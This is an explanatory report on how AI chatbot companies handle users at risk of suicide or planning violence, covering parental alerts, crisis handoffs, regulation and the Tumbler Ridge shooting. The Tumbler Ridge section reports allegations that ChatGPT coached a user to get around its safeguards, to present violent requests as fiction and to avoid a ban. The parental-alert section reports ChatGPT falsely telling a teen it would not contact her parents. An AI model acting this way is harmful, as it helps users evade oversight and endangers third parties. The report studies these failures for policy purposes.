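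Some users avoid hotlines because they fear the counsellor will send the police. The American agency that oversees the 988 crisis line says fewer than 2 percent of contacts involve emergency services. Trans Lifeline, a peer support line for transgender people, doesn't call emergency services without the caller's consent. A banner that explained such policies in one line might persuade some people to call.

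### Staying until someone else answers

In a warm handoff, the chatbot would stay in the conversation with Ruth until a counsellor answered. With her permission, it could also pass on a short summary so that she would not have to explain everything again. Software could arrange the handoff without human help if Ruth agreed.

The closest evidence comes from hospitals. In a 2018 study by Stanley and colleagues, staff at some veterans' emergency departments wrote a safety plan with each suicidal patient and phoned them after they went home. Over the next six months, about 3 percent of these patients showed suicidal behaviour, compared with about 5 percent at hospitals giving usual care. The researchers compared hospitals instead of assigning patients at random, and the plan may have helped as much as the calls. In another study that year, Gould and colleagues interviewed 550 people who had received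 follow-up calls from crisis centres, and about 80 percent credited the calls with stopping them from killing themselves. This is encouraging, but people may overestimate the effect of the calls because they are grateful for them.

A handoff to a crisis line can fail if nobody picks up. Someone who has just found the courage to talk may be put on hold and conclude that nobody cares. The chatbot should check that the line is open, offer a text service if the wait is long, and ask afterwards whether the user got through.

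In August 2025, OpenAI planned to add one-click access to emergency services and was exploring a network of licensed professionals people could reach through ChatGPT. When it launched Trusted Contact in May 2026, OpenAI still described ChatGPT as encouraging users to contact hotlines, with no live transfer to a counsellor.

### Telling someone the user knows

An alert to a friend or parent is hard to undo, so a person should decide, and OpenAI has reviewers check both kinds.

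OpenAI's Trusted Contact became available on 7 May 2026. The nominated adult must accept the role within a week, and either that person or the user can end the arrangement later. The alert includes a link to advice on how to talk to someone in crisis. The announcement describes social connection as one of the most important protections against suicide but includes no evidence that the alerts reduce attempts.

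One trial makes the idea plausible. Cheryl King and colleagues asked teenagers in hospital for suicide risk to nominate adults who cared about them, then trained these adults and phoned them every week for three months. The first results were modest, with no clear effect on suicide attempts. But 11 to 14 years later, two of the 223 teenagers whose adults had received this support had died, compared with 13 of the 225 who had received only the usual care. With only 15 deaths, the size of the effect is very uncertain. The adults in the trial also received far more support than someone who is only emailed a link.

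The scheme will miss many of the people who most need it. A lonely user may have nobody to nominate. Users who turn to a chatbot because they fear being a burden, as many did in Ajmani's survey, may be unwilling to ask a friend to take on the role.

Teenagers have less choice. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, alerts are on by default once a parent and teenager have linked their accounts. Trained reviewers check for a serious self-harm concern or signs of disordered eating before the parent receives an alert. The alert describes the type of concern without quoting the conversation. A teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, but the parent is told. In *Introducing parental controls* (2025), OpenAI accepts that some alerts will be false alarms because it considers acting better than staying silent.

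That reasoning assumes the parent is safe to tell. One of Common Sense Media's invented teenagers lived with an abusive father and wrote that he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. An alert could put such a teenager in more danger, and OpenAI's help page describes no alternative for this case. The reviewer needs to be able to contact another adult or a child protection service.

### The test of the parental alerts

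Common Sense Media tried to find out how serious a conversation must be before a parent hears about it. Its testers created more than a dozen free ChatGPT accounts for invented teenagers, linked each one to a parent's account before the first message, and left the settings unchanged. They used four characters:

- Amara, 14, who asks for a suicide plan after a breakup;
- Priya, 13, who has a history of self-harm and asks how to injure herself more severely;
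- Vivian, 17, who is restricting her food after treatment for an eating disorder, and reports fainting;
- Elise, 16, who has been purging for a year and hides it from her family.

Each conversation had a fixed length, from under five minutes to 45 minutes, or up to an hour for two of the characters. All were explicit from the first few exchanges. One tester wrote that they only needed to settle on a suicide plan and follow it through. No parent account received an alert, either within OpenAI's one-hour target or later.

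Alerts did arrive in the nonprofit's broader testing, which went on for weeks.

| | Before the teen launch | After the teen launch |
|---|---|---|
| Age on the account | 13 | 13 |
| Prompts sent | 990 | 450 |
| Prompts that psychiatrists judged to need a crisis resource | 541 | 251 |
| Alerts received | 2 | 2 |
| Delay | 3 hours and 3 days after the first serious message | Within an hour of testing on the topic |

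The alerts sent after the launch did not give the time of the conversation and were not repeated when the testers went on discussing suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. Common Sense Media concludes that alerts depend on a history of sensitive conversations rather than on how serious any one of them is. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT for homework for a year and then reveals a suicide plan would get no more protection than one with a new account.

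OpenAI objects that Common Sense Media's testers didn't wait long enough. Before publication, it told the nonprofit that accounts must be linked for about three hours before a parent can receive alerts, and it later added this to a help page. Common Sense Media checked and found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. According to NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026), Tom Siegel, who led the testing, replied that several accounts had passed the waiting period and still produced no alert.

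### Detection, review or delivery?

For the accounts that were too new, OpenAI's system could not have sent an alert even if a detector had flagged the conversation and a reviewer had upheld the flag. This is still a serious weakness, because a parent who links the accounts after a frightening evening may assume that the alerts cover that night.

The accounts that had been linked for longer are harder to explain. People outside OpenAI cannot tell whether a detector missed the conversations, a reviewer dismissed them or never reached them, or the message failed to go out.

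Two of the four alerts arrived within the hour, so all three stages can work at that speed. One took three days, which suggests either a slow queue or a detector that waits for evidence to build up. Common Sense Media favours the second explanation, but its older accounts differed from the new ones in several ways. They had been linked for longer, at least some were paid, and the testers had sent them hundreds of prompts, each of which was another chance to set off an alert.

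The number of fair tests also matters. If five of the new accounts had been linked for long enough, a system that caught 45 percent of such conversations would still have a 5 percent chance of sending no alert for any of the five. The test is therefore good evidence that the alerts are unreliable, which is what parents need to know, but it cannot show that they never work on a new account.

A better test would link every account a day in advance and then run the same script on all of them. One third of the accounts would have no history, one third would have past homework conversations, and one third would have past sensitive conversations. OpenAI could find the answer faster by checking its logs for when a detector flagged each existing test account, when a reviewer opened it, and what the reviewer decided.

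ChatGPT also wrongly told a test account posing as a 16-year-old girl that it would not contact her parents, although parental alerts were switched on. A teenager who relied on that promise and then learned that her parents had been alerted would have good reason not to confide again.

### A person takes over the chat

In a takeover, a trained staff member replaces the chatbot and writes to the user. A reviewer or the detector would have to start the takeover, and the user should know at once that a person is now writing.

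Crisis text lines show that trained people can support someone through written messages, but no trial appears to have tested a sudden switch from a chatbot to a human. The switch might reassure Ruth that a person cares, or it might frighten her into closing the app, particularly if she chose a chatbot because it was not a person. The staff member who took over would need a counsellor's training, which most content reviewers don't have.

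Staffing is another obstacle. In the example with one million weekly users, two reviewers could read the roughly 570 serious flags a week. If each case instead needed an hour of conversation, the company would need 19 counsellors per million users, or 15,200 for 800 million, with enough of them working overnight in every language. Most companies would do better to pay existing crisis centres to take these conversations.

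In early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no AI company that passed self-harm cases to its own human helpers. Smaller services do more in some respects. When Common Sense Media tested mental health apps made for teenagers, an explicit disclosure led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes.

### Sending the police or an ambulance

Active rescue, which means sending emergency services without the person's cooperation, can save someone who has already taken an overdose and cannot or will not call for help. Crisis lines use it sparingly. In a 2016 study, Gould and colleagues examined 491 calls to American crisis centres from people at imminent risk. Counsellors got the caller to cooperate in staying safe in 76 percent of the calls and used active rescue in 25 percent, with a few calls involving both. So even when risk is imminent, a skilled counsellor can usually avoid a forced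 rescue by talking with the caller.

Whether people fare better in hospital after a rescue depends on how acute the danger was. Eric Ross and colleagues (2024) analysed almost 200,000 visits by suicidal American veterans to emergency and urgent care. Patients admitted to a psychiatric ward were about as likely to attempt suicide over the next year as those who were sent home. But among patients who had attempted suicide within the past day, those admitted had a risk about 7 to 10 percentage points lower. Most of the patients were men, and the study compared patients statistically instead of assigning them to admission at random.

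Forced admission looks worse when the case for it is doubtful. Natalia Emanuel, Pim Welle and Valentin Bolotnyy (2025) studied involuntary hospitalisation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where the result of a borderline case depends partly on which doctor is on duty. Among people whom some doctors would have admitted and others would not, admission nearly doubled the chance of dying by suicide or overdose within three months. The researchers link the increase partly to the disruption of people's jobs and housing. The finding doesn't apply to clear emergencies, on which the doctors would agree, but it is a strong reason not to send rescuers on the basis of an ambiguous chat.

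There is little evidence on rescues prompted by automated detection. Facebook has scanned posts for signs of suicide since 2017, and Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that the scanning had helped emergency services reach about 3,500 people in a year. The company did not publish how many of them were in danger or how they fared.

OpenAI says it does not refer self-harm cases to the police because of "the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions". Privacy alone does not fully justify this, since OpenAI does refer some threats against other people, which are made in equally private chats. A suicidal user endangers nobody else, which strengthens their claim to decide for themselves, but this argument is less convincing when the user is 13 or has already lost consciousness. It seems a better reason for restraint that a police visit could be violent or traumatic, and that referrals could teach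 users to hide their thoughts.

OpenAI's position on teenagers is less settled. In September 2025 it was working out when to contact the police or other emergency services, for example if it detected an imminent threat to life and could not reach a parent. On its current help page for parents, OpenAI does not list this among its own steps and tells parents to call emergency services themselves. No major AI company appears to have announced since early 2026 that it sends rescuers to suicidal users.

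### What California and China require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) bars companion chatbots from talking to users unless the operator has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish details of the protocol online. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees.

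The law defines a companion chatbot broadly, as one that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs across several interactions. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. The law probably covers ChatGPT, because many people use it for company as well as work.

From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year, so the first reports should cover 2026. California's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish the data. The counts will be hard to interpret because a company with a poor detector will report few referrals, and so will a company with few users in distress. A company that shows a banner after every mention of sadness will report many. The counts would be far more useful alongside the number of users, the precision of the detector and the share of people who tapped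 the helpline, but the law doesn't require companies to report any of these.

It also requires nothing beyond a referral. An operator can comply without employing a single reviewer or contacting anybody.

China began with a more demanding approach. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* explains that the December 2025 draft required providers to pass cases of suicide or self-harm to human operators and to contact a guardian or emergency contact. The duty to take over applied when a user explicitly stated an intention to act, so Ruth would not have triggered it before Friday, and perhaps not even then. Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law at Yale, criticised the takeover requirement because of the cost of staffing it and because a provider could have complied by having an untrained employee talk to a suicidal user.

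The government issued the final rules on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July, according to *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation by the Tokyo law firm City-Yuwa. They reportedly require a provider to intervene in a crisis and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The duty to intervene could still include the takeover duty, so a provider should not assume from such summaries that the takeover duty was dropped. The rules also ban content that encourages self-harm or suicide, according to Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026).

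The scope may matter as much as the duties. When the draft appeared, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) found it unclear whether the rules would cover only AI companions or nearly all chatbots. The final rules apply to services that provide ongoing emotional interaction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). General assistants may therefore not be covered, even though people confide in them too.

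The risk with California's law is that users are left to call a phone number on their own. China's law involves a relative whether or not the user wants it, so users who know this may avoid talking about suicide or self-harm. Neither government has published evidence that its approach prevents deaths.

### A protocol for three users

The steps below are recommendations based on the evidence above, and they go further than any large AI company is known to go. They assume the company has reviewers on duty day and night and an agreement with a crisis centre.

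A man asking for help with a spreadsheet writes, "Honestly, this job makes me want to die." The chatbot should help with the spreadsheet and ask, in one sentence, whether he means that he is thinking of suicide. If he says it was a figure of speech, and nothing else in the conversation suggests danger, the chatbot can carry on. Software makes all of these decisions, and no member of staff reads the chat. The software keeps a short note of the remark for a limited time so that it can treat a second one the following week as more serious.

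If the user doesn't answer when asked about suicidal thoughts, the chatbot should show a helpline and ask once more later. If they say they have suicidal thoughts but no plan, it can ask what has helped before and whom they could talk to tonight, and offer to connect them with a counsellor. A reviewer needs to read the case only if the user mentions a plan, a past attempt or access to the means.

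**A stated plan.** When the chatbot asks Ruth why she wants to know about the painkiller, she says she is going to take the tablets tomorrow night, while her parents are out. The chatbot should first ask whether she has already taken anything and whether the tablets are near her. If they are, it should ask her to put them somewhere she can't easily reach or give them to an adult. It should then offer to connect her directly to a crisis line and stay in the chat while she waits. It should also tell her that a staff member will read the conversation and may contact her parents.

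A reviewer should open the case within ten minutes, even though Ruth's plan is for tomorrow. In a 2009 study by Eberhard Deisenhammer and colleagues, nearly half of 82 patients who had survived a suicide attempt recalled acting within ten minutes of first thinking of it. Ruth has been thinking about suicide for longer than that, but she could still bring her plan forward.

The reviewer reads all three conversations for signs that Ruth is afraid of her parents and finds none. If the accounts are linked, the reviewer then phones Ruth's mother, because an email might go unread until morning. The mother needs to know that Ruth may be planning an overdose, when Ruth wrote about it, and that the medicines in the house should be locked away, but she does not need the transcript. If Ruth had described violence at home, the reviewer would ask her to name another adult and involve a child protection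 service if necessary.

If no parent has linked an account, the crisis centre's counsellor should try to agree on a safety plan with Ruth and get her permission to call someone. The company should not send the police while she is still talking and willing to take these steps. The chatbot or the counsellor should contact her again the next day and after the weekend.

If a user writes that they have just taken an overdose, the chatbot should tell them to call the emergency number immediately, show a button that dials it, and ask for their address and whether anyone is with them. It should use short sentences and leave out everything else. Some overdoses cause few symptoms at first, so the user needs medical help even if they say they feel fine.

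The case must reach a person within a minute or two. In the earlier police example, a review that adds 5 units of harm is worthwhile up to a probability of 89 percent, compared with 49 percent for one that adds 50. A company that wants people to make this decision must therefore staff it like an emergency service, and a target of an hour is much too slow.

The reviewer should bring the crisis centre's counsellor into the chat and ask the man to agree to an ambulance. If he refuses or stops replying, the reviewer should send one anyway, provided the conversation gives good reason to believe him. The reviewer should request medical staff rather than police where the local service allows it, and should mention any weapon. If the man has a trusted contact, a second staff member should phone them at the same time.

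Finding the user may be the hardest part of sending emergency help. An IP address often identifies only the city, and the billing address may be years out of date. In the United States, a 911 call from the company's office reaches dispatchers near that office, so staff need direct numbers for dispatch centres across the country. The user's trusted contact may be the only person who knows where the user lives.

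If an ambulance crew finds that the user was writing fiction, the company should apologise, tell him exactly what it disclosed and to whom, and delete the case from his account's risk record.

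## Deciding whether to tell the police about a threat to others

A user who plans to attack someone endangers a person outside the conversation. OpenAI therefore reports some threats against others to the police, although it doesn't report users who endanger only themselves. Failing to report a dangerous user can be fatal, and so can reporting a harmless one, yet the company has to decide mainly from what the user has typed. Much of the current debate stems from a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia.

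### From the first flag to the attack

Over several days in June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's automated system flagged the account and sent it to human reviewers. About a dozen employees then discussed it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which relays *Wall Street Journal* reporting. Some saw signs of real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, but the managers decided against it.

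OpenAI banned the account and did not tell the police. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, later wrote to Canada's AI minister that OpenAI had not identified "credible and imminent planning" at the time. Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT.

On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five children and an educational assistant at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured. The Canadian Press (2026) reported that OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the attack. Once her name was public, OpenAI found the second account and reported it to the RCMP too.

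The detector flagged the right account in June 2025, eight months before the attack, and the case reached people who could have called the police. A more accurate detector would not have changed their decision.

OpenAI's software for recognising banned users who return missed her second account. She had opened it on the same device, according to court documents described in NPR's *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (2026).

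### Who decided, and why

People who were at the school and relatives of the victims are suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, counts seven cases filed in April and thirty more on 2 September. The plaintiffs dispute OpenAI's account of the decision, and EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports further claims from a complaint amended on 8 December.

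| Question | What the plaintiffs allege | What OpenAI says |
|---|---|---|
| What did the reviewers find? | A credible threat against real people, which investigators twice recommended reporting to the RCMP | No credible and imminent planning |
| Who decided against a report? | Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, or someone under him, with Altman's approval | Neither Lehane nor Altman was involved |
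| What was the motive? | Protecting the company's reputation and valuation | Public relations and valuation played no part |

No court has ruled on these claims. Which version is true matters for other companies because the remedies differ. If public relations staff overruled trained investigators, the company should change who decides, but if the staff honestly applied the threshold they had, it should change the threshold.

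OpenAI has accepted that it should have reported the account. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reports that Altman apologised in April, writing that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account to the police under its revised criteria.

Hindsight makes it easy to judge the decision too harshly. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar accounts its reviewers closed without telling the police, or how many of those users went on to hurt someone. If the reviewers closed hundreds of such accounts and only one user went on to kill, their choice was much harder than it now appears.

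In March 2026 the AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked OpenAI to review every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to tell the RCMP, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026). A review that broad would mean rereading the messages of many harmless users. Reviewing only the borderline cases closed under the old criteria would be good practice for any company that loosens its criteria. By O'Leary's account, OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with outside experts several months before her letter, so it might have reviewed the June case again before the attack.

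### What ChatGPT told the attacker

In September 2026 the magazine *Mother Jones* revealed some of Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT. The chatbot had taught her to get around its safeguards, according to the summary of the findings in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026). It also gave her tips on avoiding another ban, according to *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (MobileSyrup, 2026).

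OpenAI tried to keep the logs secret, but on 3 December a federal judge allowed the publication of most of the exchanges, excluding the specific guidance on weapons and explosives, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*. Court filings then quoted the chats. ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar, "You're basically operating in stealth mode now," after she opened the second account.

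The complaints also allege that ChatGPT advised her to present violent requests as fiction, wrote scenes that resembled the later attack, and told her that a shooting would make her famous. According to the complaints, she asked more than 100 questions about explosives and about modifying her guns, and ChatGPT treated them as routine. ChatGPT's last message came on the day of the attack, in a conversation titled "School Shooting Timing". The plaintiffs' lawyers chose these passages, and the full logs might give a different picture of how ChatGPT usually answered her.

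In its 6 December motion to dismiss the case, OpenAI says ChatGPT declined more than 1,800 of the user's prompts and urged her to seek professional help in over 500 messages, EconoTimes reports. OpenAI also says more than 10,000 messages did not mention the school or any plaintiff.

The first figure supports OpenAI's case that the model often behaved well, but it also raises doubts about the company's monitoring. Software can easily find a user whom the chatbot has refused hundreds of times, even if each request looks like fiction. If many of the refusals came after June 2025, a simple count of refusals per account could have flagged the second account for a reviewer.

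ChatGPT also discussed the ban with Van Rootselaar. It told her that the law requires platforms to report credible threats of mass violence, and that since nobody had contacted her, OpenAI had probably just enforced its terms of service. American federal law contains no such general duty, but ChatGPT was right that OpenAI had only enforced its terms. A banned user who hears nothing more can guess that the police don't know.

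### How the threshold moved

According to Gizmodo, OpenAI's policy in 2025 allowed its reviewers to report a user who posed an imminent threat to others. In the Tumbler Ridge case, a company spokeswoman said the standard was a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

OpenAI's current policy keeps the words "imminent" and "credible" but accepts weaker evidence for them, since it does not require a user to have mentioned the target, means and timing of an attack.

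The next table compares the two versions on invented cases. The answers are judgments, since OpenAI has not published its detailed criteria.

| What the user writes | Older criteria | Current criteria |
|---|---|---|
| He will stab his former manager tonight and has bought the knife | Report | Report |
| A teenager describes school shootings for days and admires past attackers, but names no school or date | No report | Probably report |
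| A man asks when his former wife leaves work and says she will be sorry | Probably no report | Probably report |
| A novelist asks for realistic shooting scenes and checks details about guns | No report | No report, but a mistake is more likely |
| A woman is frightened by unwanted images of hurting her baby | No report | No report, but a mistake is more likely |
| A student jokes that he'll kill his flatmate at six o'clock with a frying pan | Possibly a false report | Possibly a false report |
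| A careful attacker asks only ordinary questions | No report | No report |

The older criteria mostly protect people who talk about violence in general terms from being reported, but they miss attackers who talk the same way. They can still lead to false reports, since the joke about the frying pan includes a target, a time and a weapon. The current criteria catch more people like Van Rootselaar. Their false reports are most likely to involve novelists, angry former partners who would never act, and people whose violent thoughts are a symptom of illness.

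Suppose, using invented numbers, that investigators assess 10,000 users in a year and 20 of them will attack someone. Under strict criteria, they report 5 of the attackers and 10 harmless users. Under looser criteria, they report 15 of the attackers and 200 harmless users. The looser criteria add 10 correct reports and 190 false ones, so 5 percent of the additional reports are correct.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how harmful each mistake is. In the earlier police example, a wrongful visit had a harm of 50 and a missed case had a harm of 100, so a visit was worthwhile above a 33 percent probability. A school shooting is far worse, so suppose its harm is 5,000. If the police stopped every attacker they heard about, a report would be worthwhile above about 1 percent (50 ÷ 5,050), and the looser criteria would be clearly better.

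The police won't stop every attacker who is reported. If they stop one in ten, a correct report prevents only 500 units of harm on average. The threshold for reporting then rises to about 9 percent, and the additional reports do more harm than good. With these figures, the looser criteria are worth adopting only if the police stop at least about one reported attacker in five.

The Tumbler Ridge case shows how uncertain that number is. The police had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. The plaintiffs argue that officers who already knew this might have seen the need to intervene if OpenAI had reported her. But a report might have led only to another visit like the earlier ones.

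### How well anyone predicts violence

Professionals who meet people face to face predict violence only moderately well. In 1993 Charles Lidz, Edward Mulvey and William Gardner published a study of patients in a psychiatric emergency department. Over the next six months, 53 percent of the patients whom clinicians expected to be violent were violent, compared with 36 percent of similar patients who had caused no concern. The clinicians' predictions about female patients were no better than chance.

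Structured tools help predict violence, but mainly where violence is common. In 2012 Seena Fazel and colleagues pooled results from 73 samples totaling nearly 25,000 people, many of them prisoners or psychiatric patients. Tools designed to predict violence flagged 92 percent of the people who later became violent, but rated only 36 percent of those who did not as low risk. About four in ten of the people they flagged went on to be violent.

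Such a tool would not work for screening chatbot users. If one user in 10,000 were going to commit a serious attack, a tool with the same recall and specificity would flag so many others that only one in every 7,000 users it flagged would be a future attacker. Companies do better because they first narrow the field to people who write about violence, but attacks are rare even in that group.

Evidence from school shootings is more hopeful. In 2002 the US Secret Service and the Department of Education published a study of 37 attacks on American schools. In about four out of five, at least one other person, usually a friend or classmate, had known that the attacker was thinking about or planning the attack. Few of the attackers had threatened their targets directly. Both findings support the looser criteria, because a rule that required an explicit threat would miss most such attackers.

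But the study included only attackers, so it can't show how many other teenagers say similar things and never hurt anyone. A company needs that number to estimate how many of its reports would be false.

Drawing on research like this, specialists in threat assessment distinguish making a threat from posing one, and they look for steps towards an attack, such as getting a weapon or visiting the site. A chat log contains only some of these facts. Before Van Rootselaar's attack, the information was split between three organisations. The police knew about the guns and the earlier visits, OpenAI had the conversations, and the gaming platform Roblox had her alleged simulation of a mass shooting in a shopping mall.

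The best reason to report a threat without being certain is that the police can check the company's evidence against their own records before anyone visits. This works only if the police treat the report as a lead. If they treat it as proof, their decisions will have all the weaknesses of the company's prediction.

### More than 200 reports in three months

OpenAI made 200 or more referrals from July to September 2026, or about 15 a week. At that scale, investigators can spend hours on each one, so limited staff time is not a good excuse for careless reports.

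The figure gives little indication of whether the reports were right. Rijo notes that OpenAI has not broken it down by country or agency, separated threats against particular people from broader plots, or given the number of arrests or charges. OpenAI also has not published a figure for an earlier quarter, so outsiders can't tell how much the looser criteria raised the number.

OpenAI says governments sent it 146 requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026, along with 28 emergency requests. The company now volunteers reports to the authorities more often than governments ask it for content. This matters because no judge checks a voluntary report, whereas a government generally needs a warrant or other legal process to get someone's messages.

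The Community Safety Report due in early 2027 will cover July to December 2026 and include anonymised examples. The most useful information it could contain is the share of referrals in which the police found a real danger, the share in which they found none, and what happened to the people in the second group. OpenAI may have to ask the police for this information, which it could do routinely with every referral.

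### Two contested arrests

OpenAI said that its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news reports as support. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida, and the other was about a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. According to Rijo, who relies on a Kyrgyz news site's summary of a BBC report, OpenAI passed information about the farmer to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice.

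The authorities accuse him of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. They held him for 54 days and released him on 13 August, with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching the boy. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, not ChatGPT's replies.

That objection is serious, whatever the truth about the man. "Then I shoot the officer at the gate" could be a plan or the next move in a story the chatbot began. Investigators can't tell which without both sides of the conversation, so a company should always include the chatbot's replies, even when they embarrass it.

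If he spent 54 days in custody, the police arrested him around 20 June. OpenAI must have reported him before then, so he can't be one of the 200 people it reported in the third quarter. The case shows that a report can lead to an arrest, but it doesn't help outsiders judge that quarter's figure.

*Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026), which draws on the local broadcaster WINK News, describes how Anthropic's software flagged a Florida woman's conversations with Claude. She had allegedly written about a plan to "shoot up" a sheriff's office near her home in Bonita Springs. An employee read the conversations, and Anthropic judged the threat credible and informed the local police.

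The police arrested her, and she is now charged with making a written threat of violence, a second-degree felony in Florida. Nearly everything known about the case comes from the authorities. The county sheriff said she admitted using Claude like a "diary". Wilkins's article contains no statement from her or a lawyer, and an arrest does not show that she meant to attack anyone.

The diary remark also raises a legal question, because Florida's law on written threats applies when someone sends or posts a threat in a way that allows another person to view it. A threat emailed to the sheriff would clearly qualify. A message to a chatbot qualifies less clearly if the writer believed that no person would read it. A prosecutor could answer that Anthropic's staff were able to read it, but then the company's safety review would have helped turn a private remark into a crime.

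That is different from preventing an attack. A police visit can protect the people at the sheriff's office whether or not anyone brings a charge. If companies' reports regularly lead to prosecutions for words alone, users will have good reason to see the chatbot as an informer.

### What a therapist has to do

People who want companies to report threats often compare those companies to therapists. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They questioned him, found him rational and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her about two months later.

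Her parents sued, and in 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. This can mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps. The court wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins". Many American states have since adopted a duty to warn or protect, while others only permit therapists to break confidentiality.

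The comparison with therapists supports reporting, because if a life is worth more than the confidentiality of therapy, which the law protects strongly, it is presumably worth more than the privacy of a chat with a commercial service. OpenAI also had an exact record of what the user wrote, which therapists rarely have. If the Tumbler Ridge complaints are right, ChatGPT helped to develop the plan, while a therapist would only have listened to it. That would give the company a stronger reason to act than a bystander has.

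In other respects a company is in a weaker position than a therapist. A therapist knows the patient, can ask another question and can watch how the person answers, while a company's investigator reads the words of a stranger who may be using a false name. A licensing board can also revoke a therapist's licence for breaking a confidence without good reason, but no comparable body disciplines a company that reports too many people.

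Even California's duty to protect others is narrower than many people think. Under a later state law, a therapist can be liable for failing to protect someone only if the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. In 1980 the state's Supreme Court rejected a claim against a county that had released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood. A therapist who heard a patient describe massacres without naming a place or a person might therefore have had no legal duty to warn anyone. OpenAI's current criteria can lead to a report in such a case, so they go further than the California rule that people cite to support them.

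Telling the police about a threat may not protect the intended victim. In the Tarasoff case, the psychologist told the police about his patient's threat, but the patient still killed Tatiana Tarasoff. OpenAI's published policy describes notifying law enforcement when there is a credible risk to others, but it has no specific step for warning the intended victim. When a user threatens a named former wife, the company should at least ask the police whether they have told her.

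### Who gets hurt by a report

A false report can be deadly. In December 2017 a hoax caller told police in Wichita, Kansas, that he had shot his father and was holding his family hostage. An officer sent to the address he gave shot and killed Andrew Finch, an unarmed 28-year-old who had opened his front door. Police responding to a report from an AI company will also expect someone dangerous, and the person they meet may be in a mental health crisis and not follow their instructions.

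Hoaxers could exploit the companies' reports. Someone who wanted to send armed officers to a colleague's house could type threats into the colleague's unlocked laptop. The log would look genuine, and it would come from a large company rather than an anonymous caller. Before reporting threats, investigators should therefore check whether they fit the account's history and usual writing style, and tell the police about any mismatch.

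The danger also depends on where the user lives. In the Brazilian case, the information passed through two governments before it reached local investigators. A report to a police force that tortures suspects, or that treats criticism of the president as terrorism, could do more harm than the threat. O'Leary promised Canada direct points of contact with its police, which should make reports there faster. A company needs to decide separately for each country which authorities it will contact, before a case arises.

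As with suicidal users, the possibility of being reported may make people stop talking to chatbots. If someone with violent thoughts trusts a chatbot enough to talk, it can suggest that they get help or give their guns to a relative. ChatGPT made over 500 such suggestions to Van Rootselaar with no visible effect, but other users may listen.

The best evidence for this effect comes from the laws that followed Tarasoff. In 2014 the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states before and after they introduced such laws and found that a mandatory duty to warn increased homicides by about 5 percent. Patients may have told their therapists less, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. The result is not conclusive, because states differ in many other ways, and chatbot users might react differently from patients. Still, it suggests that a duty to report can lead to some deaths even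 if it prevents others.

These objections are better reasons to report carefully than to stay silent. They are weak when a user names a victim, has a weapon and says when the attack will happen, because the expected harm is then so large that even a substantial risk of a bad police visit is worth taking. They are much stronger when the only evidence is that the user likes violent stories.

The cases in between are the hardest, and Van Rootselaar's appears to have been one of them in June 2025. In such cases, a company can reduce the harm of a mistaken report by giving the police more information. It should include both sides of the relevant conversation, state plainly what the user has not said, mention any sign that the user is ill or writing fiction, and ask the police to check their records before sending anyone. If the user is a teenager and the home seems safe, it may be better to contact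 the parents first.

### What the law requires

American federal law allows but does not require a service to disclose a user's messages to the authorities if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury makes disclosure necessary. The rule was written in the age of email, and lawyers may disagree about how it applies to chatbots. Online services must report apparent child abuse material, but no general federal law requires them to report a planned shooting.

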